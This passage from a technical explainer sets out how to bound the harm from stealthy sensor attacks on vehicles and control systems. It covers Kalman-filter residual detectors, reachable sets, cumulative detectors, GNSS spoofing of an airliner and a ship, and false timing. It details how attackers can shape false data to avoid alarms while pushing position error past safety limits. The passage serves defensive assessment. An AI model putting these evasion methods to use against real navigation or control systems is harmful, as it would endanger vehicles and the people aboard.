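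A search uses the result of each trial to choose the next one. The engineer needs a score for how close a run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between two vehicles. An optimisation program then alters the false data, keeps the changes that reduce the gap, and continues until the vehicles collide or the time runs out. Adaptive stress testing does this step by step through a run, usually to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Corso and colleagues cite an earlier study that used this method to find image changes causing a camera-guided aircraft to fail while taxiing. When testing for deception, it is better to leave probability out of the score, because an attacker can choose an improbable sequence as easily as a probable one.

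Jha and colleagues made their search faster by predicting which errors would be dangerous before simulating them. They measured safety as the distance the car could travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needed to stop. In one simulated case, another car changed lanes on a highway and cut this margin from 20 metres to 2. An error that increased the throttle at that moment caused a crash.

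Simulating all 98,400 possible errors would have taken 615 days. A search picked out 561 of them in less than four hours, and 460 of these caused hazards in simulation. The hazards occurred in only 68 of 7,200 scenes. The errors were accidental faults, but an attacker could use the same kind of search to choose when to act.

If they had drawn their 5,000 random trials evenly from the same 98,400 errors, they should have hit about 23 of the 460 hazards. The random trials evidently used a different mix of errors, including single-bit changes in the processor, fewer than 2% of which led to a wrong control command. The contrast between the search and the random trials therefore partly reflects this difference in errors. Even thousands of trials without a failure can mean that the engineers chose the wrong errors to test.

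### Attackers who adapt to a defence

Once engineers add a defence, they have to repeat the search with an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows about the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences for neural networks and got past all of them, even though the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. The original tests had been too weak, often because the designers had not fitted the attack closely enough to their own defence.

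New attacks have also overcome some sensor defences. Combining camera and lidar data stops many attacks on a single sensor. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have since designed objects that deceive both sensors at once, and placed false lidar data where lidar has the most influence on the combined result. Stronger attacks have undermined some newer lidars that vary their pulse timing.

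Recent evaluations have become more realistic, such as by including traffic and letting the car react, but they can still use attacks that aren't designed to avoid the defence. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, a defence called PoseGuard detected the false data in all 22 simulated runs. At 95% confidence, this supports a detection rate of at least 87% against the same attacks in similar scenes. The result doesn't establish a minimum rate against false data designed to avoid PoseGuard.

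In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri score 30 defences partly on how well the defences can adapt to new threats. Such scores can help an engineer choose which defences to try, but testers still need to attack them. The testers should know the defence and its threshold, and search for false data that cause harm without raising an alarm. They should also report how long they searched, because an attacker may search for longer.

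### Lower and upper limits on the worst case

Any successful attack found in testing sets a lower limit on the worst-case risk. If an attack succeeds in ten out of ten runs, then at 95% confidence it succeeds at least 74% of the time in those conditions. The worst attack that the threat model allows must succeed at least as often. Testers should carry out the ten runs after the search for attacks has ended, because an attack chosen as the best of many may have succeeded by luck during the search. If the runs took place in a simulator, the limit also depends on how well the simulator matches the real vehicle.

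A longer search can raise the lower limit on the worst-case risk, but it cannot set an upper limit. In the earlier example of attacks during 1 hour in 10,000, finding an attack that causes harm a tenth of the time shows that the worst-case risk is at least 11 harmful events per million hours. The risk could still be 101 if an untried attack causes harm every time. To reduce that figure, the assessor has to state assumptions about the sensors, the vehicle and the adversary, and prove from them that no allowed attack can do that much harm.

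## Bounding the error an attacker can cause without an alarm

To avoid an alarm, an attacker must keep every residual below the detector's threshold. The filter moves its estimate by a fixed fraction of the residual, so the threshold also limits how far each false reading can move the estimate. Adding up these limits gives the maximum error from any attack that raises no alarm, including untested ones.

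### The error equation

Take a single quantity, such as a vehicle's sideways position in metres, and suppose the attacker controls the only sensor that measures it. From one step to the next,

next true value = a × true value + command + process noise

The number a describes what the quantity does when left alone. For a ship's position a is 1, because a ship 10 metres off its line stays there until something moves it. For a floating platform whose moorings pull it a tenth of the way back at every step, a is 0.9. Process noise stands for random disturbances such as gusts. The filter predicts by the same rule, without the noise, and adds its correction:

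next prediction = a × prediction + command + gain × residual

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the error, meaning the true value minus the prediction:

new error = a × old error − gain × residual + process noise

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, derive the same equation for any number of quantities and sensors. The gain here is the earlier K multiplied by a, because the correction is carried forward one step. The command cancels out, so a good autopilot does not shrink the error. Like the captain of the yacht in 2013, it keeps the estimated position, rather than the real one, on the planned line. Sensor noise enters only through the residual, which the attacker now chooses.

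### A limit of 15 metres, or no limit

Suppose the residual normally has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the gain is 0.5, and the detector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds 3 metres in either direction. The attacker does the most harm by holding the residual at −3 metres, which adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 metres to the error at every step. The table shows the resulting bias, ignoring process noise.

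| Steps under attack | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 10 | 9.8 m | 15 m | 24 m |
| 20 | 13.2 m | 30 m | 86 m |
| 50 | 14.9 m | 75 m | 1,750 m |
| Limit | 15 m | None | None |

On the moored platform, the error shrinks by a tenth at each step. At 15 metres it shrinks by 1.5 metres, which equals what the attacker adds, so it stops growing. In general the limit is gain × threshold / (1 − a). With process noise of variance 0.356, which is consistent with the other figures, the normal error has a standard deviation of 0.75 metres and rarely exceeds three times that, about 2.2 metres. The attacker can therefore cause a bias almost seven times as large as the error the designer expects.

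When a is 1, the system's own dynamics do not reduce the error. In normal operation, true sensor readings correct it and keep the three-sigma error to about 2.1 metres if the process noise has a variance of 0.25. The attacker has replaced those readings, so the error grows by 1.5 metres per step, limited only by the attack duration in the threat model. An attack of up to 20 steps therefore cannot push the bias past an alert limit of 30 metres. When a is above 1, as for a drone that tips over without constant correction from its controller, each step also amplifies the existing error.

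Losing the true readings also lets random disturbances build up. On the platform, the scatter around the planted bias rises from 0.75 to 1.37 metres, so an assessor who wants a three-sigma margin should allow about 19 metres rather than 15.

A lower gain reduces the harm because the filter then relies less on the sensor. Halving the gain on the platform, with the same noise and false-alarm rate, cuts the largest planted bias from 15 metres to 7.9 and raises the normal three-sigma error only from 2.2 metres to 2.4. Murguia and Ruths point out that a gain of zero would remove the attacker's influence, but the filter would then ignore the sensor. They therefore minimise that influence subject to a limit on how strongly ordinary noise affects the residual. In a simulated system with two quantities, this lowered the gain on the measured one from 1.16 to 0.13 within the same limit. The limit does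 not directly guarantee an accurate estimate, so the designer has to check accuracy separately.

These figures assume an attacker who knows the filter's prediction exactly. Murguia and Ruths assume this, and also give the attacker every sensor, to get an upper limit on what real attackers could do. An attacker whose guess of the prediction was off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres would have to aim for a residual of about −1.6 metres to keep alarms as rare as usual. The bias on the platform would then level off at about 8 metres.

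### Attacks that keep the usual alarm rate

An attacker who keeps every residual within the three-sigma threshold also stops the false alarms that normally occur in about one in 370 tests. A healthy system has only a 1% chance of going 1,700 tests without an alarm, so a long run without one is evidence of an attack. Murguia and Ruths call this strategy a zero-alarm attack and contrast it with a hidden attack, which raises alarms exactly as often as before.

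A hidden attack can cause a much larger error. The attacker can exceed the threshold by any amount one time in 370, and a crew used to false alarms may dismiss the alarm. A single residual of 10,000 metres would move the estimate by 5,000 metres. Murguia and Ruths conclude that monitoring only the alarm rate does not limit the error.

They restore a limit by assuming that the residuals also keep their normal average and variance, which additional detectors could check. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average at most 1/k of the time. The squared residual in the example averages 1, so it exceeds 25 at most 4% of the time. The residual therefore stays within 5 metres at least 96% of the time, whatever pattern the attacker chooses. A simpler way to protect the estimate is to discard any reading that raises an alarm, so that no correction exceeds the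 gain times the threshold, though the filter will occasionally discard a good reading too.

### Reachable sets and the ellipses around them

The reachable set contains all the errors that an allowed attack can produce. For the platform, without process noise, it is the interval from −15 to 15 metres. A real vehicle's filter estimates several quantities at once, such as position, speed and heading, and an error in one affects the others. The reachable set then has a complicated shape that engineers usually can't compute exactly.

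Instead, they enclose it in an ellipse, or an ellipsoid when there are more than two quantities. They look for an ellipse such that an error that starts inside it stays inside, whatever the permitted residuals and disturbances. The interval for the platform has this property, because 0.9 × 15 + 1.5 = 15. For larger systems, the property becomes a set of matrix inequalities, and standard software can find the smallest ellipse that satisfies them.

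If the ellipse lies within the alert limit, the system is safe against every attack the threat model allows. If part of it lies outside, the result is inconclusive, because the ellipse also contains errors that no attack can cause. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) computes one ellipsoid for noise and another for the attack, which shows how much of the error the attacker causes. It then adds the two, much as the platform's 15 metres and 4 metres add up to 19.

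Normally distributed noise can take any value, so no ellipse can contain every possible error. Murguia and Ruths cut the noise and the residual off at a chosen probability. With a 1% false-alarm rate, for example, they allow for the smallest 99% of disturbances at each step. The chance that 100 independent disturbances all stay within the cut-off is 37%. One disturbance beyond the cut-off may not push the error outside the ellipse, but the ellipse is no longer guaranteed to contain it. An assessor therefore can't use 99% as the probability of staying inside the ellipse for a whole journey, or 1% as the integrity risk.

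When Murguia and Ruths raise the false-alarm rate in their example from 1% to 20%, the ellipse given by their formula shrinks to a little more than half its original width. Few operators would accept false alarms in one test out of five for that reduction.

*Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems under Sensor Attacks (extended preprint)* (2018) proposes the volume of the reachable set as a measure of security, calculated separately for each group of sensors an attacker might control. This helps a designer decide which sensors to protect first. But volume can be a misleading measure of danger. An ellipse that extends 100 metres in one direction and 1 metre in the other has less than half the area of a circle with a radius of 15 metres, yet only the ellipse crosses a 30-metre alert limit. *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) uses the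 ellipsoid more directly, to monitor whether the system is safe.

### When the undetected error has no limit

With several sensors, the attacker may control only some of them, and the others may reveal the error. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, studied a linear system with normally distributed noise and a Kalman filter. They give a necessary and sufficient condition for an attacker to destabilise it without setting off its failure detector. In outline, some pattern of error must persist or grow by itself, as when a is 1 or more. Every sensor that would show this pattern must be under the attacker's control, and the attacker must be able to start the pattern by feeding false readings to the filter. A ship whose only position sensor is GPS meets all of these conditions. (Mo's web page notes that one of the proofs was wrong but that the theorem holds.)

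Some of these attacks hardly affect the residual. If a is 1.1 and the error has reached 1 metre, the attacker can keep the residual normal just by shifting each reading by the current error, and after 50 more steps the error is 117 metres. *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (Sui, Mo and colleagues, 2020) calls an attack stealthy if it changes the residual by a limited amount, and strictly stealthy if it doesn't change the residual at all. It gives conditions under which each kind can destabilise a system, and covers false control commands as well as false readings.

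*Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020) examines an estimator that, roughly speaking, finds the explanation requiring the fewest false sensors. With that estimator, undetected errors can grow without limit even if the physical system is stable. The 15-metre limit on the platform therefore depends on the filter as well as the moorings. The paper also shows that authenticating the messages from some sensors, even intermittently, prevents unlimited errors.

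Those results concern particular filters and detectors. In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) study attacks that no detector could find. They define an attack as undetectable if the resulting readings exactly match those of an unattacked system that started in a different state. For example, if a ship starts 50 metres east of its line and the attacker subtracts 50 metres from every reading, the readings match those of a ship that started on the line, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two cases.

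For linear systems without noise, Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that undetectable attacks exist exactly when the system, as seen through the attacked components, has an invariant zero, meaning that its internal state can be driven in some way without affecting any reading. Engineers can check for one using the system's equations before building anything. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) applies the result to electricity grids and finds that a detector that tracks readings over time can expose attacks that a check at a single moment would miss, possibly with fewer measurements.

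Identifying which sensors are reporting false data is harder than detecting that some are. An attack on three sensors is ambiguous if an attack on three others could have produced the same readings, so the analyst has to rule out undetectable attacks on every set of six. With 20 sensors, there are 38,760 such sets.

### Single-step and cumulative detectors

Holding the residual at −3 metres is an obvious pattern to anyone who looks at several residuals together. A cumulative detector does this by keeping a running score:

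new score = old score + size of residual − allowance (or zero, if that is negative)

The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a limit, then resets the score to zero. The allowance has to be larger than the average size of a normal residual, which is 0.8 metres in the example, so that the score usually stays low. With an allowance of 1 metre and a limit of 5, the detector raises false alarms less often than the single-step test with a 3-metre threshold.

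| | Single-step | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Largest residual the attacker can sustain | 3 m | 1 m |
| Largest bias when a = 0.9 | 15 m | 7.5 m |
| Bias after 100 steps when a = 1 | 150 m | 52.5 m |

The attacker can keep the residual at 1 metre indefinitely without triggering the cumulative detector, and can add a further 5 metres once. On the platform, the steady 1-metre residual produces 5 metres of bias, and adding the extra 5 metres in the last step increases the bias by 2.5 metres. When a is 1, the bias still grows without limit, but at a third of the speed.

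In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) compared the two kinds of detector on real equipment. They plotted the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. The better detector allows less deviation at the same rate of false alarms. The usual plot, which shows the share of attacks detected against the rate of false alarms, is no use for an attacker who always adapts to stay under the threshold, because the share detected is zero by definition.

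One test used a tank in a room-sized water treatment plant. The controller closed the inlet when the sensor reported 0.8 metres, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 metres. The attacker made the reported level rise more slowly than the real one, and a gap of 0.3 metres was enough to cause a spill. In 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each, the single-step detector prevented spills only with thresholds so low that it raised many false alarms. The cumulative detector prevented them with a false alarm about every 170 minutes. That interval is a rough figure because it comes from only eight hours of normal operation, long enough for about three false alarms.

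The cumulative detector also did better than the single-step test on data from a large US water utility and in a simulated power grid. In the grid simulation, the single-step test did better only at settings that produced a false alarm every few seconds. Yet most of the detection papers that Urbina and colleagues surveyed used single-step tests.

Their attacks were greedy, meaning they took the largest permitted step immediately. A greedy attack on the platform would use the extra 5 metres in the first step. Its effect would then fade, so the bias would never exceed 5 metres, whereas an attacker who waits can reach 7.5 metres. The measured deviations may therefore understate the worst case, although this does not explain the cumulative detector's advantage.

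Averaging the signed residuals can further limit the error from a steady push. The average of 100 independent residuals has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, so a three-sigma threshold is 0.3 metres. When a is 1, the bias can then grow by at most 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15 metres in any 100 steps, compared with 150 metres under the single-step test. The two tests work best together, because the averaging test alone would let the attacker cause all 15 metres in a single step.

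### When the system itself is uncertain

The limit on the error is very sensitive to a. Suppose the platforms in a fleet have different moorings, each with a filter matched to it, but all use the same gain and threshold.

| a | Share of platforms | Largest planted bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 30% | 7.5 m |
| 0.90 | 50% | 15 m |
| 0.95 | 15% | 30 m |
| 0.98 | 5% | 75 m |

These limits average 18 metres, and the largest is 75. Among the worst 10% of platforms, half have a limit of 75 metres and half have a limit of 30, so the average for this group is 52.5 metres. This tail average is the conditional value-at-risk of an attack's impact. It assigns probabilities only to the moorings, which do not react to the attacker, and still assumes the most harmful attack on each platform.

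The tail average is a reasonable basis for one fleet-wide alert limit if the attacker cannot tell the platforms apart. An attacker who can tell them apart will choose the platform with the loosest moorings, and the relevant figure is then 75 metres.

### Misleading a robot within a budget

Some robots respond to separate events, such as passing a beacon, rather than estimating a position in metres. For these robots, the analyst can assume a limit on the number of readings the attacker changes, instead of on the size of the residual, and search for the most harmful change within that limit.

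*Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen, 2025) studies sensor deception against a simulated robot that crosses a grid of 25 cells from one corner to the opposite one. The centre cell is a hazard. Each move goes the intended way 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. The robot does not know which cell it is in, only which of seven sensors, if any, covers that cell. Fixed rules choose its next move from that reading and a little memory. This kind of model is called a partially observable Markov decision process. Before the run, the attacker may permanently replace some readings with others, as long as the total cost of the replacements stays within a set limit.

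For a given choice of false readings, the probability of entering the hazard follows from a set of simple equations. It is 1 in the hazard and 0 at the goal. Everywhere else, it is the average of the probabilities in the cells the robot might enter next, weighted by how likely the robot is to enter each one. False readings change the robot's moves and therefore the weights.

| Attacker's budget | Probability of entering the hazard |
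|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5% |
| 1 | 72.0% |
| 2 | 86.1% |
| 3 | 86.2% |
| 4 or more | 86.4% |

Changing a single reading causes most of the harm. An assessor who assumed harm rises in proportion to the attacker's budget would badly underestimate an attacker who can reach only one sensor. The figures are exact for this model, not just lower bounds found by trial runs.

The worst change is hard to find because the number of combinations grows quickly. Even here, there are about two million ways to alter the readings. Rahmani and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. They express it as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem for which good commercial software exists. For a grid of 45 by 45 cells, the program has more than 1.6 million variables.

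The robot has no detector, so 72% is the probability of harm whether or not a detector would have caught the attack. Checking whether the sequence of readings made sense might stop some of these attacks. But the attacker has to fix the changes in advance, and one who could alter readings during the run might succeed more often.

*Optimal Sensor Deception to Deviate from an Allowed Itinerary* (Rahmani, Ahadi and Fu, 2023) adds the requirement of stealth and reverses the roles. An intruder alters a building's sensors before following a forbidden route through it, so that the record matches an allowed route. The paper measures security by the minimum cost of an alteration that works for every forbidden route the intruder might take. In an example based on the floor plan of a German museum, swapping three pairs of room sensors is enough. As with Pasqualetti and colleagues' undetectable attacks,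 a run with no attack could have produced the same record.

### Where the bounds fail

A limit calculated from the wrong model can be far too low. Suppose the designer believes that a is 0.9, but looser moorings make it 0.98. If the controller keeps the estimated position at zero, the attacker can push the platform 75 metres away instead of the calculated 15. The mistake would be hard to notice in normal operation, because when the platform is 2 metres off centre, the two values of a give predictions only 16 centimetres apart.

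A related problem is that a model of a nonlinear system may be accurate only near the normal operating point. If the moorings stopped pulling once the platform was more than 10 metres off centre, the attack would push it past that point in 11 steps, and the error would then grow by 1.5 metres per step without limit. The calculated limit of 15 metres would not hold, because it assumes that the moorings keep pulling beyond 10 metres.

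Urbina and colleagues saw how much the model matters when they attacked the pH sensor in the water treatment plant. The process is highly nonlinear, and water with a pH below 5 damages the equipment. In their first trials, a simple linear model with a cumulative detector caught every attack. But when the attacker adapted to the detector, the pH fell below 5 in less than three minutes, even with a more elaborate linear model. With the best nonlinear model it took more than five minutes, which left more time for someone to notice the problem in another way.

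The calculations also assume that the system was working normally when the attack began. If the platform's estimate is already 50 metres wrong when the detector is switched on, that error fades to about 6 metres after 20 steps. A ship's error would not fade, so all 50 metres would be added to any error the attacker caused later. Chen, Kar and Moura (2015), in *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information*, study how much it helps to have some information about the starting state that the attacker cannot alter. This information makes some otherwise undetectable attacks detectable, but not all. A ship has it when leaving a surveyed berth, but not when restarting its navigation system in an area with interference.

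## Two bounds worked out: an aircraft on approach and a ship at sea

The limits in the last section show how far an attacker can push the error without an alarm. Noise also affects whether the alarm sounds, so an assessor needs the integrity risk too. Two studies have calculated this risk for attackers who falsify satellite navigation and choose the false data to do the most harm. Assuming an attack is under way, the risk is a few in a million for an airliner on final approach and about two in three for a ship at sea.

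### An airliner with honest inertial sensors

*An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position* (Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues, 2017) simulates a Boeing 747 on final approach. The aircraft carries inertial sensors, which need no outside signal. A Kalman filter uses them to predict the aircraft's position half a second ahead, then corrects the prediction with satellite measurements. The threat model assumes that the attacker falsifies every satellite measurement but none of the inertial readings. The attacker also tracks the aircraft from the ground, for example with a laser, and knows the exact error models of the filter and the tracking equipment.

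The attacker needs to track the aircraft because the false signal has to match its movements. Gusts shake the aircraft, and the autopilot changes its path in response to the false altitude. The inertial sensors register these movements at once, so a false signal that omits the movements produces large residuals.

The detector squares each residual, divides the square by the residual's variance in normal operation, and adds up the results from the start of monitoring. In the main example, an attack lasting 140 seconds, the published threshold is consistent with ten residuals at each of 281 moments, or 2,810 in all. Without an attack, the sum would then average 2,810 with a standard deviation of 75. The detector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds about 3,180, which noise alone would cause one time in a million.

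### The most harmful pattern of false data

False data shift the average altitude error and also raise the average of the detector's sum. Tanıl and colleagues compare the two effects with a ratio that they call the failure mode slope:

slope² = (average altitude error)² / rise in the average sum

Doubling all the false data doubles the error and quadruples the rise, so the slope stays the same and depends only on how the false data are spread over time. The analysis can therefore find the worst case in two steps. A formula gives the pattern with the largest slope, and a computer then tries different sizes of that pattern until it finds the highest integrity risk.

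In the 140-second example, the worst attack causes an average error of 9.7 metres and raises the average sum by about 718. The slope is 9.7/√718, or 0.36 metres. A pattern that caused the same error but raised the sum by 1,600 would have a slope of 0.24 metres and would be much easier to detect.

The worst pattern of false data starts small and grows. The filter uses satellite readings to estimate the errors of its inertial sensors, so early false readings corrupt those estimates. Larger false readings later on then differ less from the filter's predictions than they otherwise would.

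### Why the risk is a product of two probabilities

Once the false data are fixed,

integrity risk = probability that the error exceeds the alert limit × probability of no alarm

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the two events are independent. They are, even though both depend on the same filter and the same readings, because the Kalman gain already gives the best correction. If a large residual still indicated a large remaining error, the filter could have made a better one.

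The earlier Kalman filter example, with a prediction variance of 64, a sensor variance of 36 and a gain of 0.64, shows this in numbers. The residual is the prediction error plus the sensor error. After the correction, the remaining error is 0.36 times the prediction error minus 0.64 times the sensor error. The covariance of the two, which measures how far they vary together, is

0.36 × 64 − 0.64 × 36 = 0

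For normally distributed errors, zero covariance means independence. False data shift the average errors, but the errors stay independent. With a gain of 0.5, the covariance would be 14 and the product formula would no longer be exact. A designer who lowers the gain to reduce an attacker's influence, or whose noise model is wrong, therefore has to calculate the joint probability.

The table shows the choice of attack size for a 10-metre alert limit. The figures are approximate and were back-calculated from the published threshold, slope and risk.

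| Average altitude error | Probability of exceeding 10 m | Probability of no alarm | Integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 m | 2.3% | 175 in a million | 4.0 in a million |
| 9.7 m | 11.5% | 51 in a million | 5.9 in a million |
| 10.0 m | 50% | 6.4 in a million | 3.2 in a million |

A larger attack is more likely to push the error past the limit but much more likely to raise an alarm. The attacker does best by aiming slightly below the limit and relying on noise to carry the error past it.

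### Attack time and tracking accuracy

The figure of 5.9 in a million assumes that the attacker tracks the aircraft perfectly. The risk also depends heavily on how long the attack lasts. It was below 1 in 10 million for attacks shorter than 135 seconds and became high for much longer ones.

With more time, an attacker can build up the same error using a smaller false acceleration. By a rough calculation, a 10-metre error in 140 seconds requires the false signal to depart from the aircraft's true motion at a steady 0.001 metres per second squared, about ten times the constant error assumed for the accelerometers. Over seven and a half minutes, the required acceleration would be no larger than the accelerometer error. More frequent satellite readings also helped the attacker by giving more opportunities to spoil the calibration.

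The attacker's tracking errors help the defender. If the attacker's altitude measurements had random errors with a standard deviation above 4 millimetres, the integrity risk stayed below 1 in a billion. These errors enter the satellite readings but not the inertial ones, and the detector adds up the differences between the two. Tanıl and colleagues consider tracking to within 4 millimetres unrealistic for any combination of existing lasers, radars and cameras.

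### What the simulation leaves unproved

No aircraft flew in this study, and because of computing limits, Tanıl and colleagues averaged the risk over only 20 random sets of tracking errors. Suppose one set in a thousand gave the attacker a 1% chance of success. The true average risk would then be at least 10 in a million, but a sample of 20 would include no such set 98% of the time. The result supports the claim that tracking errors make detection easier, but it is weak evidence for a probability as small as 1 in a billion.

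The calculation also treats tracking errors as unrelated from one moment to the next. An attacker could smooth them, but this delays the response to the aircraft's movements and may make the attack easier to detect. The 4-millimetre result applies only to tracking from outside the aircraft, not to a transmitter carried on board, as on the yacht in 2013.

The published bound applies only if monitoring begins no later than the attack. The main results assume that both start together, and in further simulations the risk fell when the attack started later. An attack that starts first could leave the filter with a false position and calibration before monitoring begins.

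### How long to monitor, and how to recover

A detector needs a long enough window to find tracking errors, because the average rise they cause in its sum grows in proportion to the number of residuals, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose the detector takes one residual every half second, tracking errors double the variance of the residuals, and the operator accepts one false alarm in 100,000 windows.

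| Window | Probability of missing the attack |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 16% |
| 100 seconds | 0.3% |
| 200 seconds | 4 in 100 million |

A fast attack could do its harm before the window ends. Even if the aircraft detects an attack, false data have already corrupted its filter. The aircraft can address both problems by keeping a second position estimate that starts from the filter's position at the beginning of the window and then uses only the inertial sensors. A large difference between the two estimates reveals a fast attack. After an alarm, the aircraft can continue on an inertial estimate that began before the attack.

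The second estimate also makes it possible to calculate a protection level, which is an upper limit on the current error. The true error should have only a small, stated probability of exceeding this limit without an alarm. The aircraft can rely on its position as long as the protection level is below the alert limit.

protection level = largest difference that raises no alarm + allowance for inertial error

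Suppose the drift in the inertial estimate has a standard deviation of 1 metre and the filter's own noise is negligible. A threshold of 4.4 metres gives one false alarm in 100,000 tests, and an allowance of 4.9 metres covers all but one inertial error in a million. The protection level is then 9.3 metres, just inside a 10-metre alert limit. If the standard deviation grows to 2 metres, the protection level doubles to 18.6 metres.

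This limit holds for any pattern of false data if the inertial estimate started from a true position. A slow attack that began earlier could have corrupted that position, so the detector has to detect the attack while an older, clean estimate is still accurate enough to use. If the tracker is more accurate, the designer needs a longer window, which raises the protection level. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumed minimum tracking error, which the defender cannot measure before an attack.

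Ordinary protection levels for satellite navigation rest on different assumptions. *Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that assigns a prior probability to each combination of faulty satellites and ignores combinations with more than a set number of simultaneous faults, because they are so improbable. It then compares position estimates calculated with the suspect satellites left out. If an attacker falsifies every satellite signal, the method has ignored the combination that occurred, and an estimate that leaves out some of the satellites still relies on false signals.

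An aircraft can also use the worst-case slope to compute a protection level during flight. The original calculation uses matrices that grow with every reading. In *Sequential Integrity Monitoring for Kalman Filter Innovations-Based Detectors*, Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues derived an update that keeps the size of the matrices fixed by the number of quantities in the filter. They tested it against faults in a single satellite, so the test does not establish how well it would work if all the satellite readings were false.

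### A ship that relies on dead reckoning

Bhatti and Humphreys used a less accurate reference, dead reckoning from a ship's compass and speed log. Neither instrument measures the current, so a false GPS position that drifts sideways at a plausible speed can be mistaken for the effect of a current.

In Bhatti and Humphreys's model, wind and current push the ship at an unknown speed with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second in each direction. The attacker moves the false position sideways at 0.1 to 1 metre per second. They exclude faster drift because no real current would explain it. After 100 minutes, the dead-reckoned position is typically wrong by about 300 metres. To keep false alarms to one a month, the detector must tolerate a sideways difference of about 1.1 kilometres.

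Their rule for the interval between tests, the lowest risk against the worst drift speed, is known as a minimax choice. For a 3-kilometre alert limit, a simplified calculation with their parameters gives these probabilities that no alarm comes in time:

| Interval between tests | Drift of 0.1 m/s | Drift of 1 m/s | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 100 minutes | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
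| 200 minutes | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The slow drift takes more than eight hours to reach the 3-kilometre limit. With tests every 100 minutes, it adds only 600 metres between tests, and each test misses that about 91% of the time. The fast drift reaches the limit in 50 minutes, so half the time it gets there before any test. In the full calculation, the best interval is also about 100 minutes, with an integrity risk of 0.67.

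With the best interval for each alert limit, the risk exceeds 0.9 for limits up to 400 metres and is near zero for limits of 7 kilometres or more. The 7-kilometre figure depends on how long the attacker can take. Bhatti and Humphreys set the slowest drift by assuming that the attacker must reach the limit before the approach ends. A drift of 0.1 metres per second would take more than 19 hours to cover 7 kilometres, which is too long for most harbour approaches but possible on an ocean crossing.

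The model of the current may also be too favourable to the defender. In the model, the current changes substantially within a few minutes, but a real current can persist for hours. A persistent current would cause more false alarms or force the designer to raise the threshold, which would let larger attacks go undetected.

### The detector on the yacht's data

After the 2013 trial, Bhatti and Humphreys ran the detector on the yacht's recorded data. They set an alert limit of 200 metres, to represent a narrow harbour approach, and considered drift speeds from 0.5 to 2 metres per second. The best interval was about 250 seconds, with a calculated risk of 0.90. At that interval, the detector has to tolerate a difference of roughly 160 metres, most of the distance to the limit.

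The trial began with a drift of 0.5 metres per second. The researchers tried five test schedules, each starting at a different moment, and none detected the attack before the yacht was 200 metres off course. They then increased the drift to 2 metres per second to make the attack obvious, and four of the five schedules detected it before the yacht was 700 metres off course. This faster stage lasted only about 250 seconds, so each schedule had time for about one test.

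The trial does not measure the integrity risk, because all five schedules used the same recording. The speed log was also broken, so the researchers had to assume a constant speed of 15 knots.

### Why the two results differ

| | Airliner | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reference | High-grade inertial sensors | Compass and speed log |
| Main uncertainty | Accelerometer error | Unknown current |
| Alert limit | 10 m in altitude | 3 km sideways |
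| Time to reach it | 140 seconds | 50 minutes to over 8 hours |
| Integrity risk under attack | 5.9 in a million | 0.67 |

The airliner's inertial sensors are accurate enough to detect the false motion, because the acceleration needed to reach the alert limit in 140 seconds is about ten times the accelerometer error. On the ship, a false drift of 0.1 metres per second is harder to detect because it is only half the standard deviation of the current. The attacker's tracking errors also matter less at sea. If the dead-reckoned position is uncertain by 300 metres, an attacker who misjudges the ship's position by 10 metres increases the variance of the residual by only about 0.1%.

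The airliner's advantage also depends on the approach being short. An attacker with perfect tracking and several more minutes could falsify the position more gradually, which raised the simulated risk. The low figure therefore does not apply to an aircraft that spends hours in an area with false signals.

A larger alert limit helps because the attacker has to maintain the deception for longer or make it more obvious. Self-driving cars have much smaller alert limits, below a metre sideways according to *Sequential Integrity Monitoring*. Bumps in the road can help reveal a false signal, as gusts do for an aircraft, but the detector has to react quickly. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) describes an earlier detector that took 15 seconds to pick up a drift of 5 metres per second. By then the false position would have moved 75 metres, and a sideways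 drift at that speed would cross a half-metre limit in a tenth of a second.

### A conditional bound on false time

Satellite navigation also supplies precise time to equipment such as power grids and mobile networks. An attacker who delays all the satellite signals equally can shift a receiver's clock without changing its position, so checking position alone would not detect the attack. Baweja (2026), in *A Conditional Timing Protection Level*, analysed a recording from a 2024 spoofing test in Norway. The receiver's own estimate of its accuracy never exceeded 51 nanoseconds, but its time was wrong by about 1.01 milliseconds, which is about 20,000 times larger.

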